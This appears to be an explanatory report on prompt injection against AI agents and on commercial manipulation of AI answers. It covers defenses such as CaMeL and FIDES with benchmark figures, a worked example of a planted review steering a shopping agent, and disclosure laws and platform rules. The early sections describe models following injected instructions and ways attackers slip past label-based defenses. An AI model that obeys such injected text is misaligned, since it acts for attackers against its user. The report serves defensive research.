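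Untrusted text can still direct newer models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that OpenAI's automated attacker consistently got past the defenses of GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that a strong adaptive attacker could make even the most robust models they tested follow injected instructions. Every model's resistance dropped as the attacker became more capable. The injected actions were harmless but unrelated to the user's task, so models couldn't resist them by detecting harm. The team switched off Gemini's safeguards outside the model, so the results don't measure the risk in a finished product.

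Kurakin and colleagues conclude that the threat is unresolved. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same view from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person does, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or affordable. It recommends limiting the damage a deceived agent can do, much as a company limits the refunds a customer service worker can issue.

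### Planning before reading

An agent can be safe even if its model is gullible, provided that the gullible part has no power to act. Simon Willison proposed such a split in 2023, and Google DeepMind built on it in CaMeL, published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and nothing from outside. It writes a plan as a short computer program that names the tools to call and their order.
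2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program.
3. When the plan needs something from an email or web page, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools. It returns a value, such as a date or a name, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the privileged model.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a security rule and either allows or denies the call.

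Suppose a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their boss and includes the boss's address in the request. The plan is to read the calendar, have the quarantined model format the entries, and email the result to that address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can corrupt the text of the email, but it can't add a step or change the recipient.

Separation alone isn't enough if the user instead asks the agent to find Bob's address in a message channel and write to him. The plan is still correct, but an attacker who posts in the channel can get the quarantined model to return a different address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and the rules use these tags.

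### Labels and the rule

Tracking data in this way is called information-flow control, and it is much older than language models. *SPA* (2026) traces the part most relevant here to a computer security principle that untrustworthy data should not influence actions that require trustworthy data.

In the simplest version, every piece of data has one of two labels, T for trusted or U for untrusted. The user's request is T and a public web page is U. When the agent derives a value z from x and y, software combines their labels:

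label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ means "take the less trusted of the two", so T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U. A summary of one trusted memo and one web page is untrusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give this rule for an action with real consequences, such as a payment:

label(decision to call the tool) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument n) = T

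If any part of a call is untrusted, the software treats the whole call as untrusted and blocks it. The wording of an injected order doesn't affect this calculation, so rephrasing it doesn't help the attacker.

A second kind of label protects secrets by listing who may read each piece of data. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one file, and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may receive text based on both.

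With labels, an ordinary agent that reads one untrusted email becomes untrusted itself and can take no further important action. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that avoids this by replacing untrusted text with a named placeholder. The planning model can pass the placeholder to a tool without seeing the text. If the plan depends on the content, a quarantined model can answer a narrow question about it, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A rule can let the planner see a yes-or-no answer, which is too short to contain an instruction.

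The guarantee assumes that the labels are right and that the user's message and the tools are trustworthy. The "Summarize with AI" buttons would defeat it, because their hidden instructions arrive in the user's own message and are therefore labeled T. The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned tool descriptions, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) state in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

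### What the guarantee costs

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an undefended GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo and none when FIDES enforced its rules. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks completed.

| Tasks | GPT-4o, no defense | GPT-4o, labels and rules only | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 |
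| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

Hiding untrusted text let the agent complete many of the tasks that labels alone had blocked, except in travel, and a stronger model completed more. Some of the remaining failures are deliberate, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Later reruns by other teams found a larger drop in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues got 49 of 97 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 22 of the failures the plan itself didn't do what the user wanted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports 18 of 48 with CaMeL's rules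 switched on, and about twice that for its own labeled design. The reruns used different models and setups, so the differences between their results reflect those choices as much as CaMeL itself.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons make the undefended agent look better than it should, because in practice it would have to ask its user before every important action. With the model o3-mini, an agent that did so needed about 48 approvals over the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19, with similar numbers of tasks completed. If nobody was available to approve anything, the ordinary agent finished 24 percent of tasks, while the team's own design, which takes the rules into account when planning, finished 59 percent. This is a fair point about agents that handle money or private data, though it matters less for an agent that only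 searches and summarizes.

The designs work best when the agent's steps don't depend on what it reads. Kolluri and colleagues tested an ordinary agent and one of their own design on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the site and model, and never diverted theirs, which completed at least as many tasks. But the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so their agent didn't need to read what strangers had written.

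An agent that operates a computer through its screen is at the other extreme. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write in advance what to do in each situation that might appear on the screen. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add a branch but could influence which one the agent took, for instance with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice.

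### Buying a blood-pressure monitor

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a well-reviewed blood-pressure monitor for at most $80 from the user's regular pharmacy. From this request alone, the planner writes a program that lists the pharmacy's monitors, has the quarantined model turn each review into a score from 1 to 5, orders the monitor with the highest average, and pays the pharmacy with the saved card.

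One review contains a hidden instruction to send the money to another account. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it has no payment tool, so the most it can do is return the attacker's account number in place of a value the plan asked for. If that number ended up as the payee, the payment rule would block the call because the number would be labeled U.

That protection depends on what the rule checks. Nikolaou and colleagues include a rule that forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount is untrusted. Costa and colleagues, in their AgentDojo tests, checked only whether the decision to pay was trusted, not whether the payment details were. That check would not protect a plan that took the payee from a web page. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) has the agent ask the user for any security-critical value that neither the user nor an authorized source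 has supplied.

The strictest rule would also block legitimate purchases, because the price and the choice of monitor come from pages that outsiders can influence. Workable rules have to treat the parts of the purchase differently.

| Part of the purchase | Source | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to buy | User's request | T | Must be trusted |
| Payee | User's saved pharmacy account | T | Must be trusted |
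| Delivery address | User's profile | T | Must be trusted |
| Price | Product page | U | At most $80 |
| Choice of monitor | Customer reviews | U | Any monitor the pharmacy sells |

Now suppose monitor A has ten reviews averaging 4.3, and monitor B has four averaging 4.25. The agent would buy A. B's maker then plants a review saying that the monitor matched the doctor's readings every morning for six months. The review scores 5, so B's average rises to (4 × 4.25 + 5) / 5 = 4.4, and the agent buys B.

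This purchase passes every check in the table. The review contains no instruction, and the quarantined model worked correctly. The check in the last row has to allow untrusted data because the user asked for a choice based on reviews. Scoring each review separately, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend for product reviews, prevents one review from changing how the model reads the others, but they acknowledge that an attacker could get the same boost "by simply writing a good review". Asking the user for confirmation probably wouldn't help either, since a well-reviewed monitor at $62 looks just like what the user wanted.

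Reducing untrusted text to a narrow answer doesn't stop it from influencing the agent's decision. In a worked example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks FIDES to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The planner sees only the word "true", not the reviews. That word can't carry an injected command, but it determines whether the agent books the hotel, and fake reviews can change it.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They didn't count an attack as successful if it only made the agent recommend a place in its answer, because their design doesn't protect against that. They say an operator could restrict such answers to trusted sources, but this might make the agent much less useful. For the monitor, that could mean relying on published accuracy tests instead of customer reviews, and the choice would then depend on who paid for the tests and which results they published.

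Correct labels and rules guarantee that the agent will pay only the pharmacy, spend no more than $80 and ship to the right address, but they don't guarantee that the monitor measures blood pressure accurately.

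## Do disclosure, bans and platform rules reduce the influence?

A manufacturer can pay people to praise its blood-pressure monitor no matter how a shopping agent is designed. But a law can require those people to disclose the payment, and a search company can demote their posts. Medicine has tried similar rules for years, with mixed results.

### Publishing the payments

Some US states made drug companies report payments to doctors before the federal Open Payments database existed. In 2012, Genevieve Pham-Kanter, Caleb Alexander and Kavita Nair reported that the laws in Maine and West Virginia had at most a small effect on whether doctors switched from branded drugs to generics. Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda later found a clearer effect in Massachusetts, which introduced its law in 2009. Doctors in its border counties reduced their prescribing in all three drug classes studied,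 relative to doctors just across the state line. The researchers suggest the doctors had started to watch their own behavior. But Massachusetts restricted meals and gifts at about the same time, so disclosure may account for only part of the fall.

Few patients use disclosed information about industry payments to doctors. In a national survey from around the time Open Payments went online in 2014, Pham-Kanter and colleagues found that 65 percent of respondents had recently seen a doctor who had received an industry payment, but only 5 percent knew whether their own doctor had received one. Carey, Lieber and Miller studied payments that companies had to report, and found that prescribing still rose after them.

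### When disclosure makes the advice worse

In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but got advice from someone who had seen it up close. The guessers and some of the advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while other advisers earned more if it was high.

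| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate by another $4. The guessers discounted the advice more, but not enough, so their guesses went up. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had warned the guessers, or may have been making up for the discount they expected.

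An experiment with coins in a jar is very different from a doctor's decision about what to prescribe, and disclosure can also discourage people from taking the money. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. This deterrent works on people with a reputation to protect, which an anonymous forum account doesn't have.

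### Limits on panels, and public registers of trials

Many medical organizations go further than disclosure and limit who may write their guidelines. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, asked organizations which of 18 safeguards they used. Each additional safeguard was associated with 9 percent fewer recommendations in favor of patented products and 32 percent more against them. The safeguards may not have caused this difference, because organizations that adopt many of them may already be more skeptical of industry.

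Organizations also did not always follow their own safeguards. Of the 41 that required most panel members to be free of conflicts, 25 published a guideline in 2012 for which most panel members disclosed financial ties to industry. Only 15 of 60 organizations had a procedure for dealing with violations.

The best-known evidence for trial registration comes from Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, who in 2015 examined 55 large heart trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register their trials and name the main outcome in advance, 2 (8 percent) did. About half of the later trials still showed a benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Without registration, a researcher could have presented that benefit as the main result.

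Ordinary heart care also improved over the same period, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects. The comparison can't separate these explanations from registration. Kaplan and Irvin also found that industry co-sponsorship made no difference, so registration may have reduced bias from researchers' hopes more than bias from companies' interests.

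Readers can also use a register to see how many studies exist, which the reader of the five selected studies could not do. But a register brings missing results to light only if someone enforces the deadline for posting them. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials legally required to post results, 41 percent had posted them on time and 64 percent had posted them at all. By then, the US government had not fined anyone for failing to comply.

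### Google's rule for AI answers

On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI-written answers in its search engine, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. The policies now define spam as including "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from results. The change added no new prohibitions, but made clear that existing ones, such as those on hidden text and mass-produced pages of little value, apply to AI answers.

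In a guide published the same day, Google advises sellers only that seeking inauthentic "mentions" of products in blogs, videos and forums "isn't as helpful as it might seem". Google's spam policies don't list inauthentic mentions as a separate offense.

Several of the policies depend on why someone produced a page, which the page rarely reveals. Scaled content abuse, for example, means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that Google took years to develop reliable detection of purchased links, and predicts that detection of manufactured mentions will follow a similar course.

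Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, which is one reason to place an advertisement on a respected site. Google's site reputation policy targets this practice, but on August 30, according to *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026), Google stopped applying manual penalties under the policy to results shown in the European Economic Area. It may instead rank the section containing the advertisement separately from the rest of the site. The European Commission had opened an investigation of the policy in November 2025. Forums are exempt from the policy, and volunteers do much of the work of removing spam from them. The r/Biohackers moderators, for example, banned two whole subjects.

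Many companies publish lists of the "best" products in their field and put themselves first, but some evidence suggests this tactic now works poorly. The search consultant Lily Ray checked 100 queries about business software. Of the Google AI answers that cited such a list, 83 percent did not recommend the company that had published it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. Ray sells advice on such problems, and the figure doesn't show how often Google would have recommended these companies without their lists. In *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, Ray wrote that the lists had been "highly effective" before January 2026.

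Google can enforce its policies only in its own search engine, so a seller who loses their ranking there can still publish pages meant to influence the answers of ChatGPT or Doubao.

### Consumer law and the Chinese campaign

US law already covers much paid praise. The Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides require anyone who endorses a product to disclose a "material connection" to the seller, such as a payment or a free sample, if readers wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much they trust the endorsement. Since October 2024, a separate rule has banned fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive. A company that pays someone to pose as a satisfied customer on Reddit breaks the law whether a person or a machine reads the post.

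Endorsement rules work less well when a reviewer discloses a payment but an AI system leaves the disclosure out of its summary. The reviewer has complied, but the reader sees only a recommendation. The rules also do little about selective publication, since a company may publish its favorable test results under its own name and leave out the rest.

In China, the internet regulator made "AI data poisoning" a main target of an enforcement campaign after the March 2026 exposé, according to Beijing Youth Daily. Laws on advertising and unfair competition already prohibit false claims and ads that readers can't recognize as ads, but violations are harder to prove. Lian Yunbo, the AI specialist who warned of synthetic consensus, told the newspaper that an AI answer distorted today may be normal tomorrow. The brand can blame its vendor, the vendor can call the work optimization, and the AI provider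 can say it only collected what was online.

### A label on the answer

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose moving the disclosure from the source page to the AI answer. The AI service would show a label when a source it used carries a clear commercial signal, such as an affiliate link or the web code that marks a sponsored link. They limit the labels to clear signals because a false label would hurt honest publishers.

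However, these signals mostly come from people who already disclose. Suppose an AI system draws on 100 pages, 40 of them paid for, and only 10 of those 40 are labeled. A reader who assumes the 90 unlabeled pages are independent would be wrong about 30 of them, or one in three. Wen and colleagues recognize that sellers who hide their motives can outcompete those who advertise openly. They want platforms to demote hidden promotion, but platforms would still have to detect it.

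Wen and colleagues also worry that a few AI services now choose the evidence for a great many people, so a small change in retrieval can redirect the attention of many of them. In a small test with 30 pairs of questions, rewording a question always changed which websites the Gemini models cited. They want services to explain how they select sources and to offer a button that shows alternative evidence. They also want outside auditors to ask the same questions repeatedly over several weeks, which they estimate would cost $50 to $300. They don't propose a cap on any source's share.

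A button that runs a second search for opposing documents may be more useful than a warning label. In tests by Yang and colleagues, documents from the other side reduced the influence far more than a warning did. But the researchers knew which side each document took, and a second search on the open web could return more posts from the same seller.

### Making honest content pay

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, try to change what sellers gain from. Their model is a repeated game. In each round, a supplier sees the platform's current defense and rewrites its pages to win citations. The platform compares the old and new versions and adjusts its defense. Page i's chance of a citation rises with the score

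vᵢ = βqᵢ − αmᵢ + λnᵢ + bᵢ

where q is the page's useful quality, m is the amount of citation-seeking manipulation, n is the number of checkable facts that the rewrite makes more prominent, and b is noise. The platform sets the penalty α and the reward λ.

Most defenses only penalize manipulation. Xu and colleagues show that the platform's best penalty shrinks as quality and manipulation become more correlated, because penalizing manipulation then also penalizes good pages. Beyond a certain correlation, the best penalty is zero, and suppliers have little reason to improve their pages.

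The proposed mechanism, VCR, adds a reward for highlighting facts that the old page supports. If a seller of earbuds rewrites a page to highlight battery life, sweat resistance and weight, and the old page supports all three, the new page earns three credits. Calling the earbuds "industry-leading" earns none and counts as a sign of manipulation. The credits offset the page's suspicion score, and the platform ranks the least suspicious pages first.

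The main result is a score called Net. Let O be the citation score of the original pages, R the score after rewriting with no defense, and D the score after rewriting with the defense on. Then

Net = (R − D)/R + (D − O)/O

The first term is the share of the supplier's visibility that the defense removes, and the second is the supplier's gain or loss compared with never rewriting. VCR had the highest Net in all nine combinations of three question sets and three models, beating the best alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points.

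That result is weaker than it sounds, because the formula simplifies to

Net = (D/R) × (R − O)/O

For a given set of rewrites, a stronger defense lowers D and therefore Net. Net is high when the rewrites would have gained a lot of visibility without any defense. The last column of this table shows approximately how large that gain would have been, calculated from the published scores for shopping questions on a Gemini model.

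| Defense | Visibility removed | Supplier's change from original | Net | Gain from rewriting with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 2.7% | −2.0% | 0.7 | +0.7% |
| Remove suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% | −0.6 | −1.2% |
| Delete suspicious phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% | −1.0 | −1.0% |
| VCR | 14.4% | +2.2% | 16.6 | +19.4% |

VCR scored highest mainly because suppliers who faced it wrote pages that attracted more citations. More citations would be good if the pages were better, and an AI grader did rate them slightly higher, at 0.760 on a scale of 0 to 1 compared with 0.741 for the best alternative. The answers that users saw improved less, from 0.515 to 0.520. Suppliers who knew the rule and tried to exploit it lowered Net but didn't eliminate VCR's advantage.

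The platform checks a claim against the earlier version of the seller's own page, so a false battery-life claim that was on the page from the start earns credit. Xu and colleagues avoided checking against outside sources because many fabricated claims escaped detection when they let an attacker create a supporting page. But a new page has no earlier version and can't earn credit, which excludes new sellers as well as freshly planted posts. A seller could also collect credits by highlighting only its favorable facts.

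### Informing or manipulating

Companies have legitimate reasons to write for AI systems. If an assistant tells customers that a company has discontinued a monitor it still sells, the company should be able to publish a correction where the assistant will find it. Small sellers have a further reason, because models' training data already covers the famous brands. In its guide, Google encourages shops to keep their product and business details current and to publish first-hand reviews. CXL's *Google’s AI search optimization guide is right about the basics* argues that genuine participation in forums and review sites is also legitimate, and that Google fails to distinguish it from faking mentions. That distinction is sound, although CXL serves marketers.

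Authorities set different limits on acceptable influence. The table applies their tests to a new forum post that truthfully praises a monitor but hides that the manufacturer paid for the post.

| Who draws the line | Test | Result for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Did the writer disclose the payment? | Illegal |
| Google | Was the main purpose to manipulate rankings or AI answers? | Spam, if Google can infer the purpose |
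| Fu Zhong, a Chinese legal consultant quoted by Beijing Youth Daily | Is any of it false? | Acceptable |
| Wen and colleagues | Is it truthful and verifiable? | Harmless in content, but needs a label |
| Xu and colleagues | Did the earlier page support the claims? | No credit, because there is no earlier page |

Payment is the clearest basis for a rule because a court can't inspect motives, but it can demand an invoice. A rule that banned only false claims would allow most of the selective promotion that influenced doctors.

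Those who decide which kinds of influence are acceptable may also have a stake in the decision. Google sells advertising to the companies whose unpaid promotion it polices. In China, an advertising association official quoted by Beijing Youth Daily said DeepSeek now treats government sites, registered brand sites and central state media as core sources, and independent accounts without a news license as high-risk. Some news executives and academics want the government to issue a whitelist of approved sources for all models. Wang Sheng, who licenses content for People's Daily Online, told the newspaper that the exposé had been good news for the media.
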